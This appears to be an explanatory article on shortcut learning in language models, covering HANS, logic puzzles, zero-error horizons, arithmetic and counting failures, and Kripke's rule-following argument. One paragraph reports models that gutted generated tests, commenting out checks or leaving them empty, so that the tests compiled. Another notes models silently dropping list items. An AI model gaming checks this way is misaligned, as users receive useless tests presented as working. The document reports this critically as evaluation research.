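The extra training could replace one shortcut with another. In one experiment, the researchers added passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses, but none that did. BERT then got 0% right on passive premises that did entail their hypotheses, probably because it had learned that passive premises never entail anything.

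### One hundred training runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On MNLI's development set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and each pair of models gave the same label to an average of 93.1% of the items.

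On HANS pairs where the word-overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across runs. On the subject–object swaps, it ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. BERT's 0% in the original HANS study was therefore at the bottom of the range, and another run might have scored much higher. Other failures were consistent. For example, no run got more than 4% of the non-entailed passives right. A developer who trained one model and looked only at its MNLI score could not have told where in these ranges it fell.

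The 100 models are an example of underspecification, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats as a threat to the credibility of machine learning. Some shortcuts do not depend on underspecification. The clue words in SNLI raise a model's score, so the test favours models that use them. By contrast, MNLI's score hardly depends on how a model treats overlapping sentences, so how it ends up treating them is largely a matter of chance.

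The runs differ in more than their scores. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models that did relatively well on the overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and a basin is a region of weights where it is low. Models on the direct path between one group's weights and the other's would fit MNLI worse.

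### Logic problems sampled in two ways

HANS contains kinds of sentence that are rare in MNLI, so unfamiliar inputs might explain some of the failures. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by inventing SimpleLogic, a closed set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists some facts ("Alice is smart") and rules ("If smart, evil"), and asks whether another adjective follows. The adjectives are only labels, so solving a puzzle takes no knowledge of the world. Each puzzle requires between 0 and 6 reasoning steps. Zhang and colleagues also constructed by hand a set of weights with which BERT solves every such puzzle of up to ten steps, so the model's design does not prevent it from solving them.

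The researchers generated puzzles in two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and then works out which adjectives follow. The "labels first" method decides which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules that agree with that choice. Both methods can produce every SimpleLogic puzzle, but with different probabilities. They generated 560,000 puzzles each way and trained a separate BERT model on each set. The table gives the accuracy of both models, in per cent, by number of reasoning steps.

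| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

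The labels-first model solves 99.0% of its own six-step puzzles but only 66.9% of the other set's one-step puzzles, so it can't just be reasoning correctly for a few steps and then making mistakes, as the rules-first model might seem to do. Training on both sets didn't solve the problem. The resulting model scored at least 95.6% at every depth on the mixture, but 55.2% on six-step puzzles from a slightly altered version of the labels-first method.

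One cue the models could use is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more conclusions provable but never fewer, so "true" is a better guess when there are more rules. In the rules-first set, the answer is "true" for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the set, in which the number of rules, up to 80, did not help predict the answer. The original model's accuracy on six-step puzzles fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this version. Training a model on the balanced version raised accuracy on six-step labels-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%, so the cue accounts for only part of the failure.

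Removing every cue would require generating far more puzzles. Suppose a proportion p of the puzzles with some feature have the answer "true", where p is more than half. To balance them, a researcher has to discard true ones until there are as many true as false, which leaves a fraction 2(1 − p) of the puzzles. Keeping the data set the same size then means generating 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many. For puzzles with 15 facts, p is 0.908 and the factor is about 5.4. If the puzzles also have a certain average rule length and exactly 58 rules, p is 0.991 and the factor is about 56. These cues come from the logic itself, whereas more careful crowd workers could have avoided some of the clues in SNLI.

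### Why training favours the easier cue

Underspecification makes it possible for a model to learn a shortcut, and the training loss is part of the reason this happens so often. The usual loss for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. With two possible answers, the strength of the correction to the model's output score is 1 − p. A model that is guessing has p = 0.5, so the correction is 0.5. Once a cue has raised p to 0.99, the correction is 0.01, which is 50 times weaker. The first cue the model learns therefore removes most of the pressure to learn another. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that this loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

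Examples where the cue fails still produce strong corrections. But if there are only a few such examples, the model can memorise them or handle them with another shortcut, as with the negations in MNLI.

Models tend to learn simple cues first. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on BERT-era models, describes reading-comprehension models that learned a shortcut in the first few training iterations. It also cites evidence that longer fine-tuning improves performance on out-of-distribution tests. But which cues are simple depends on the learner. The network that sorted stars and moons by location was fully connected, with separate weights for each position in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, could not have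 taken that shortcut. Saying that training favours easy cues explains little unless researchers can measure how easy a cue is without checking whether the model learned it.

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) compared two planted cues in small models that learned to classify text as positive or negative. In one version, negative texts were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Llama 3.2 1B scored 93.2% on ordinary text when trained without this cue, but 49.0% when the cue was in 99% of the training examples. Gemma 3 1B fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. When the cue was instead a prefix, "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:", Gemma still scored 84.2%, although the prefix predicted the label just as well. A model's reliance on a cue therefore depends on more than how well the cue predicts the label. Singh used a single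 random seed throughout, so the exact figures need some caution, given the variation across the 100 runs of BERT.

### Shortcuts in prompted models

People now mostly prompt large language models with instructions, and sometimes a few examples, instead of fine-tuning them for one task. This makes shortcuts harder to define, because it is unclear what would count as an i.i.d. test. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "instinctive" shortcuts, which a model has from training, from "acquired" ones, which it picks up from examples in the prompt. A preference for the first answer option is instinctive. If every example that mentions flowers is labelled "positive", a model may acquire the rule that flowers mean "positive".

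Some of the older failures no longer appear in newer models. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several large models on HANS. GPT-4, with no examples in the prompt, scored 100% on the non-entailed word-overlap pairs, where the 100 BERT models had scored 5% to 55%. GPT-4 may have seen HANS in training, since the data set had been public for years. But it scored only 73.5% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs and 80.0% on the constituent pairs, which would be strange if it had memorised the data set.

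Yuan and colleagues also altered MNLI items in ways that should not affect the answers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when they added irrelevant truths such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses. Adding a statement that is always true changes nothing in strict logic, but a careful reader might still answer "neutral" because the premise doesn't mention colours. Some of the drop may therefore come from a different understanding of the task. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 67.3% on these items.

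Researchers disagree about whether larger models rely less on shortcuts. Du and colleagues report that larger models are more robust, but their review concentrates on fine-tuned models with fewer than a billion weights. Song and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both conclude that larger prompted models are more prone to shortcuts. The data from Yuan and colleagues suggest that the effect of size depends on the prompt. With three examples in the prompt, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights scored 75.3%, 48.5% and 3.6% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. Without examples, they scored 40.0%, 42.2% and 40.7%, which shows no trend. When the models reasoned step by step without examples, the largest scored 69.7% and the smallest 46.0%. Song and colleagues offer the possible explanation that larger models learn more from the examples in a prompt, including any misleading patterns.

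Newer models took a looser kind of shortcut in the software-testing experiment. When a generated test didn't compile, the model received the error message and had up to ten attempts to repair it. GPT-5 eventually got up to 99% of its SAP HANA tests to compile. But Bekmyradov and colleagues found that as the repairs went on, the models increasingly commented out meaningful checks or left tests empty, which makes them easy to compile but useless for catching bugs.

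### Unintended rules in visual puzzles

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looked for shortcuts in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked the models for both the finished grid and the rule in words.

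The models received each grid as a table of numbers representing colours. OpenAI's o3 completed 75.6% of the grids correctly when it could run Python code, compared with 73% for people. But it gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of the grids it got right. The figure was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted all the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the solver has to pick out the middle colour. Claude looked for the colours that occurred least often and chose the one with the second-smallest colour number, which happened to be correct. Renumbering the colours could change this rule's answer without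 changing the puzzle.

The comparison with people has two weaknesses. People saw pictures, so they could not have used the colour numbers. Also, about 19% of their rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. But that is unlikely, and people's rules mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules, which tended to refer to cells, rows and values.

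A model's stated rule is itself an output, and it may not describe how the model found the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rules matched the grids in over 90% of the cases they examined. But when they ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of the cases they could compare.

When the models received pictures instead of numbers, accuracy understated how often they had worked out the intended rule. With access to Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but got only 29.2% of the grids right. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% and got 5.8% of the grids right. The models often misjudged the size of a grid in a picture, and an answer counts as correct only if every cell matches.

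## Simple rules that strong models break

McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test for a shortcut they already suspected. If a program can compute the right answers, an evaluator can also search for errors without suspecting a specific weakness, by trying every input from the smallest upwards. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) applies this method to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. GPT-5.2 can write code that simulates fluid flow, but it gave the wrong parity for the bit string 11000.

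### Every input up to a given size

Sato's measure is the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model answers every instance correctly. It applies to one model, one task and one exact prompt. Let Tₙ be the set of all instances of size n or less, and C the set of instances that the model answers correctly under greedy decoding, which means always picking the most probable next token. Then

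zero-error horizon = max{ n : Tₙ ⊆ C }

The evaluator starts at size n = 1 and increases n until the model makes an error. That error is a counterexample of the smallest possible size, and anyone with access to the model can check it by sending the same prompt.

| Task | What "size" means | Horizon | Error at the next size | Right answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-string parity | Length of the string | 4 | 11000 | Even | Odd |
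| Multiplication | Larger of the two numbers | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Are the brackets balanced? | Length of the string | 10 | A string of 11 brackets | No | Yes |
| Fewest colours such that joined points differ | Number of points | 4 | Five points joined by four lines | 2 | 3 |

GPT-5.2 had no tools in these tests, and the multiplication prompt allowed only the integer as an answer. Reasoning did not always help. When Sato tried a bracket string in the web version of the reasoning model GPT-5.2-Thinking in January 2026, the model often wrongly classified it as balanced.

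GPT-5.2 was not guessing when it got all 30 bit strings of up to four bits right, because a model that guessed would do that only about once in a billion attempts. For multiplication, the horizon covers all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126, but GPT-5.2's answer to 127 × 82 is off by exactly 100. The bracket error is stranger, because a string with an odd number of brackets can never balance, so GPT-5.2 only had to check whether the length was even or odd.

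A random test could easily miss the multiplication error, as it could any rare error. If 127 × 82 is the only product the model gets wrong among the 16,129 products of numbers from 1 to 127, a random test of 1,000 products has a 94% chance of missing it.

A model can also have high accuracy and a very short horizon. Only 64 of the 2,046 bracket strings of up to ten characters are balanced, so a program that always answers "no" is 96.9% accurate on them. Its horizon is 1, because it fails on the two-character string "()".

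Sato found a less extreme case in Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. On the 9,801 products up to 99 × 99, the versions with 32 and 72 billion weights made 140 and 141 errors, so both score 98.6%. Their horizons are 33 and 42. The smaller model's first failure is 34 × 29, for which it answers 1,006 instead of 986.

The errors must be mostly among larger numbers. If an error rate of 1.4% applied equally to all products, the chance of getting all 1,089 products up to the horizon of 33 × 33 right would be about one in five million. Sato argues that a model relying on memorised products would have gaps among small numbers too, which would keep its horizon low. The smallest Qwen2.5 model fits this description best, since it is more often right about products that appear frequently in a large collection of web text. This correlation almost disappears in the largest model.

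The horizon depends only on the smallest input size with an error, not on how many errors the model makes at that size or beyond. GPT-5.2 might get one five-bit string wrong or all 32 and have the same horizon. One new mistake on a small input can reduce a horizon from 100 to 9. Sato considers this sensitivity useful in an alarm, but it makes the horizon a poor way to track gradual improvement. A complete check also soon becomes impractical, since there are about two million bit strings of up to 20 bits.

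### The same problem in different words

A horizon holds only for the prompt that the evaluator used. Sato measured the Qwen2.5 models with five prompts, which also differed slightly in their instructions:

| Model | "a*b=" | "Compute a x b" | "What is the product of a and b?" | "Evaluate: a * b" | "a x b = ?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights | 26 | 41 | 41 | 31 | 43 |
| 32 billion weights | 33 | 46 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
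| 72 billion weights | 42 | 40 | 40 | 45 | 43 |

The horizons of 33 and 42 come from the first prompt. With the second prompt, the 32-billion model is ahead, by 46 to 40. The smallest model in the family, with half a billion weights, has a horizon of 10 with the second prompt but 0 with the first, where it answers that 1 × 1 is 2. For safety-critical uses, Sato recommends trying several prompts and taking the lowest result. That gives 26, 33 and 40 for the three models in the table.

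Changing the details of a problem can matter too. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) uses a puzzle called the Alice in Wonderland problem. The solver is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has, and must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also his sister.

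The researchers changed details of the puzzle, such as the number of siblings, but kept its structure and difficulty the same. A model that reliably included Alice would do equally well on every version. Instead, accuracy varied strongly between versions, and many models with high benchmark scores were almost never right. Control problems in a similar form showed that the models could handle the language and the numbers. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, did clearly better than models without reasoning, but their accuracy also varied strongly.

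In the preprint *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Nezhurina et al. suggest that leaked test questions might explain the high benchmark scores, but they say they do not conclude that the models cannot reason at all. The next section discusses whether an error shows that a model lacks the rule. R1 and o1-mini are old by now, and the puzzle has been public since 2024, so newer models may have learned its answer in training.

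### Errors that grow with length

Some rules, such as those of addition, stay the same however long the input is, and only the number of steps grows. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave each of six models 10,000 random sums, 100 for every length from one digit to 100, with both numbers the same length. The prompt was "What is A + B?" with an instruction to write just the answer. This rules out written working in the reply, but not hidden reasoning before it.

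All six models became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Bie and colleagues could trace most of the errors to two kinds of mistake in long addition:

- **Misalignment.** The model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, a shift of one place turns the first number into 5,555,550, and the sum begins 567900 instead of 679011. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which a random answer would do about once in 50,000 times.
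- **Close carries.** The model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. An answer in the thirties for 10 + 19 is an example.

Together these explain 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. Claude's errors mostly involved close carries, while the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers.

GPT-5's errors also depend on how it receives numbers. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits digits into groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. GPT-5 was more accurate when a number's length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group at the end. Digit grouping can't fully explain misalignment, because models that receive one digit at a time tended to misalign numbers more often.

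Errors on close carries look independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns involve a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. With p = 1%, the model would get 86% of such sums right, and 96% of 20-digit sums. A model can therefore be right about nearly every column and still fail on many long sums. The formula predicted fairly well where the first carrying error would occur, especially for Google's Gemma 3, although several models were less likely to get the last close carry wrong.

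The same issue affects tests of even and odd numbers. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) first tested 11 models on 2,500 numbers, one at a time. Ten scored 100.0% to one decimal place, and Mistral NeMo scored 75.3%. The researchers dropped Mistral NeMo and another weak model. The remaining nine still got one of the 2,500 numbers wrong, and the researchers removed that number.

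They then gave 16 models lists of 2 to 2,000 numbers and asked how many were odd. The prompt stated that odd numbers end in 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The seven other tasks included counting positive film reviews and counting paragraphs written in English. With fewer than 50 items, models gave the exact total more than 60% of the time on every task except adding up the answers to arithmetic questions. Averaged over the tasks, every model's success rate fell noticeably once there were more than 200 items and was below 20% at 2,000.

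The collapse at 2,000 items is compatible with a very low error rate per item, because the total has to be exact. A model that mislabels one number in 1,000 has only a 14% chance of labelling 2,000 numbers without a mistake, though two opposite mistakes can cancel out in the total. When Chen and colleagues asked 12 of the models to label every item before giving the total, some runs contained only a few wrong labels. Among runs with any wrong labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 6 and Grok 4 Fast about 117. In other runs all the labels were right but the total was wrong, so the models had trouble with both labelling and counting.

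Longer text alone does not seem to be the cause. In the seven tasks other than even and odd numbers, the researchers added irrelevant sentences that more than doubled the average item length, and success rates hardly changed. The models rarely warned users about the problem. They left out some items in 171 of 4,620 runs, and suggested splitting the list into batches in only 27 of those.

### Counting identical items

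Counting is hard for models even when there is nothing to label. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked 126 model variants how many times a letter occurred in sequences such as "a, a, a, a". They defined a model's stable counting capacity as the longest sequence length at which its average error stayed below 5%.

Dai and Fan have since revised the study and made the measure stricter. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested 205 models without tools, starting with one item and adding one at a time. It defines counting capacity as the length at which a model stops giving exact answers more than half the time. Every model with a clear result eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, although many of the models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens of text.

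Claude Fable 5 reached 317. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96, below both GPT-5.2 (152) and GPT-5.4 (208). Claude Sonnet 5 reached about 90, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, reached 320. Repeated scans of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, but these gaps are larger.

This measure is less strict than the zero-error horizon because it ignores isolated slips, which accounted for the first wrong answer in 284 of 296 measurements. Past its capacity, a model's accuracy typically drops from above 80% to below 20% within a short range. Many of the wrong answers are round numbers, and others are off by a round amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash's count was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors. When Dai and Fan asked it for only the last digit of the count, it kept answering correctly up to the end of the range they tested. A test of whether the number of items was even or odd could have missed this failure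 completely.

The result also depends on how the list is formatted. One frontier model could count 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Across 16 models and 11 such formats, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in counting capacity, while format accounted for 6%. The test therefore does measure something about the models themselves.

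Reasoning helps little with counting identical items. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. With it on, the models used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero. Their explanation is that when items are identical, a written note can't identify a particular one, so a model can write "30 so far" but can't find the thirtieth "a" again. In another test, the models had to track four objects through a series of swaps, which reasoning can do by going back over the written history. Reasoning raised capacity on that test in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6.

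It is less clear how much this matters for other work. In the first version, Dai and Fan concluded that "all models lack open-ended logical generalization". In the revised version, they instead hypothesise that counting measures an ability models need for long tasks. The best support for this is a correlation between counting capacity and estimates by METR, a nonprofit, of how long a task each model can complete. The correlation is 0.74 across 24 models, after adjusting for general capability. But Dai and Fan found it by screening 66 benchmarks, and they say they have not shown that a model needs to count well to do long tasks.

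### Are the failures out of date?

AI systems made major advances in mathematics in the same period. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's launch page for a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

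Some researchers, including Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, conclude that newer models no longer fail in these simple ways. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), Bubeck called the results "wrong". He blamed a training quirk in now-obsolete models and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He was not discussing Sato's tests, but GPT-5.2 and all the models that Bie and colleagues tested are also older than GPT-5.5.

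The test conditions give defenders a further argument. Few people could work out 127 × 82 instantly, and nobody would add 75-digit numbers in their head if a calculator were available. Several of the results support this view:

- In the study by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek R1, which reasons, had an average success rate of 67.5%, compared with 39.0% for DeepSeek V3, which doesn't. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3 scored 69.4% and 37.9%.
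- *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests whether models can follow chains of stated equivalences. On the larger problems, DeepSeek V3 and V3.2 without reasoning were wrong more than 90% of the time. DeepSeek R1's error rate stayed below 1%, though it rose as the chains grew longer.
- When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short program for each sum, and Bie and colleagues found that most of its errors disappeared.

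Newer models also do better than older ones when they must answer without reasoning first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests of GPT-6 Astra with no chain of thought (CoT). It got all 500 arithmetic problems right, as GPT-5.5 had, and scored 100% on questions that require a chain of lookups, up from 63% for GPT-5.5. But it solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which combine sudoku with arithmetic. Another post, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning…*, reports that it still misses some multi-step questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes.

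Counting is the clearest evidence that newer models still have these failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.5, still loses count at about 100 items, and reasoning doesn't help the typical model. A tool would solve the problem, but only if the model uses it correctly. Even with code execution, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes didn't run any code, or copied the result incorrectly. Sato points out that a model is especially likely to skip the calculator when a problem looks easy. Bie and colleagues accept that tools or extra training could probably fix addition, but they worry that models have other weaknesses nobody has anticipated, and that fixing each one after someone finds it won't produce a reliable general-purpose system.

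Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that newer models can follow steps further than older ones could, but that most of the time they probably haven't learned the algorithm. Tal Linzen, who helped create HANS, said that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning. All the researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that negative results, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest systems.

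The evidence differs from one failure to another:

| Failure | Newest models with results | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 11000, and 127 × 82 | GPT-5.2 | Unknown, as nobody seems to have published a re-test on a later model |
| Adding long numbers | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mostly solved by running code; newer models without code remain an open question |
| Alice in Wonderland variations | DeepSeek R1, o1-mini | Less severe with reasoning; both models are old |
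| Counting odd numbers in long lists | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Less severe with reasoning, but not solved in these models |
| Counting identical items | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Still present, and reasoning gives no typical gain |

None of these results covers Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. GPT-6 Astra solved all 500 problems in an arithmetic test, but it may still get some products wrong. By the rule of three, its score is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6%, while a single wrong product among the 16,129 up to 127 × 127 would be a rate of about 0.006%. A proper re-test of a newer model would have to measure the horizon again from the beginning, not just repeat 127 × 82, because the developer may have trained the model on that published example.

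## What it takes to have learned a rule

GPT-5.2 multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126 correctly and then failed on 127 × 82. Neither the 15,876 correct products nor the wrong one settles whether it had learned to multiply. A philosophical argument about addition shows why correct answers don't prove that someone has learned a rule, and experiments on people who can define "even number" show why errors don't prove that they haven't.

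### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke published the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. (If 57 is too small, a larger number will do, because nobody has done more than finitely many sums.) Asked for 68 + 57, Jones answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" Jones has always meant a different function, "quus":

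x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

The steps below expand the two premises to which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, a lecture handout, reduces the argument.

1. All of Jones's past sums used numbers below 57.
2. Addition and quaddition give the same answers to those sums, so Jones's past answers fit both.
3. If Jones meant addition and not quaddition, some fact about Jones must make that true.
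4. No other fact about Jones, mental or physical, makes it true.
5. Therefore it is not true that Jones meant addition and not quaddition.

The same reasoning applies to what Jones means now, and to other words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic grants Jones a perfect memory and faultless arithmetic, and asks what fact there is to remember. The argument is therefore not about how anyone could know what Jones meant. Kripke called the conclusion "insane and intolerable".

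The same argument applies to parity. Suppose a classifier has labelled every number below a million correctly. Call a number "queven" if it is even and below a million, or odd and at least a million. The classifier's labels fit "queven" as well as "even". Testing 1,000,000, which is even but not queven, would decide between these two rules. It would not rule out a version of "queven" that switches at 1,000,001, and infinitely many such rules remain after any finite number of tests.

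Steps 1 and 2 alone create a problem for an evaluator. Even if there is a fact about which rule a classifier uses, no finite test can establish it, which makes this an extreme case of underspecification. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models, with the training data in place of Jones's past sums. They conclude that success on a finite test, even an out-of-distribution one, does not establish that a model has acquired the rule.

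Kripke's quus problem makes no predictions about anyone's answers. It therefore doesn't predict, as some have claimed, that accuracy will collapse on longer sums when a model has learned only the regularities of its training data. A system that added perfectly forever would face the same sceptical challenge, and so do people, so the argument can't show that models lack something people have.

### Dispositions, simplicity and internal states

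Most of the debate is about step 4. One reply is that to mean addition is to be disposed to give sums. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and in the same way Jones was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. This deals with the original quus, because someone who meant quus would be disposed to answer 5. Kripke has three objections:

- Jones's dispositions are finite. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it departs from addition only for numbers too long for Jones to take in during a lifetime. Nobody knows what Jones would answer with a vastly bigger brain, and stipulating that this enlarged Jones would carry out an intention to add assumes what needs proving.
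- People can be disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) imagines Smith, who always gets the carrying wrong and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions fix meaning, Smith is correctly computing a different function.
- A disposition describes what Jones will answer, whereas meaning addition settles what Jones ought to answer.

Defenders have tried to repair the reply. Simon Blackburn points out that a glass on Earth would also break on Alpha Centauri, although no glass could survive the journey, and suggests that Jones's dispositions extend to enormous numbers in the same way. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass would be the same kind of object there, while Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to handle them. Jared Warren counts only the answers Jones gives in normal situations, when he is sober and rested.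 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant a quus-like function and kept getting it wrong could give the same answers.

The finitude objection applies literally to a language model. A standard model accepts only a limited number of tokens, so it has finitely many possible inputs. Even a complete list of its answers would fit both addition and a rule that differs from addition only on inputs too long for the model to accept.

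Another reply is that addition is the simpler hypothesis, because quus needs an extra clause. *The paradox and the solution* (2020), a course handout, explains Kripke's objection with electrons. Physicists can't observe electrons directly, so they rely on the theory that gives the simplest explanations. A being that could see electrons wouldn't need to rely on simplicity. Simplicity therefore helps people choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic claims that even a being that could see everything in Jones's mind would find no fact about what Jones meant. David Lewis gave simplicity a bigger role by arguing that adding is a more natural way than quadding to go on doing the same thing, and that this naturalness helps determine what people mean. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions.

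Simplicity helps an evaluator more than it helps Jones. If training favours short rules, a network is unlikely to learn "queven", which switches arbitrarily at a million, but it could still learn a simple shortcut such as reading the tens digit.

The remaining reply is that something inside the learner determines which rule they learned. Jones may have learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. The sceptic then asks whether Jones meant "quount" by "count", where quounting gives a different result for large heaps. Any further instruction that explains "count" is open to the same question. Some philosophers answer that meaning addition is a basic state of mind, which nothing else explains. Kripke called this "desperate", because it doesn't explain how a finite mind could be in a state that covers infinitely many sums. Boghossian and others think Kripke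 has not shown that anything is wrong with such states.

A machine is not an easier case, even though it runs a program. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) uses a lecture that Kripke gave in 1984 to explain why. Every physical machine sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down, so saying that it multiplies means saying what it would do if it didn't malfunction. But a machine malfunctions only relative to what it is supposed to do. The same machine could be a faulty multiplier or a perfect "nultiplier", which gives 0 for enormous numbers. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner 2011) describes this reasoning as circular, because we have to idealise a machine's behaviour to know which function it computes, but we can't do that without already knowing the function.

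The designers of a calculator intend it to compute a particular function, and that intention settles which of its outputs are malfunctions. The developers of a language model also want it to give correct sums, so a benchmark can fairly mark 5 as the wrong answer to 68 + 57. But they did not write the procedure that the weights encode, and their intentions don't settle which procedure the model is carrying out imperfectly. Inspecting the weights can rule out many candidates by showing which steps the network carries out, but a researcher still needs a standard from outside the network to call one of those steps a malfunction.

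### People who call 798 odd

In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan (2013) reports that educated adults make mistakes when sorting things into categories with exact definitions. Some classified 798 as an odd number, and people often did not classify scalene triangles, which have three unequal sides, as triangles. People made these errors with and without time pressure, at various levels of education, and even when they could state the full definition.

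Many participants also treated these categories as matters of degree. A sizeable minority believed 400 is more even than 798. *the mind is not digital computer* (2013), a blog post about the study, reports that people judged older women with more grandchildren to be more "grandmotherly", and that control conditions ruled out various other explanations of the results.

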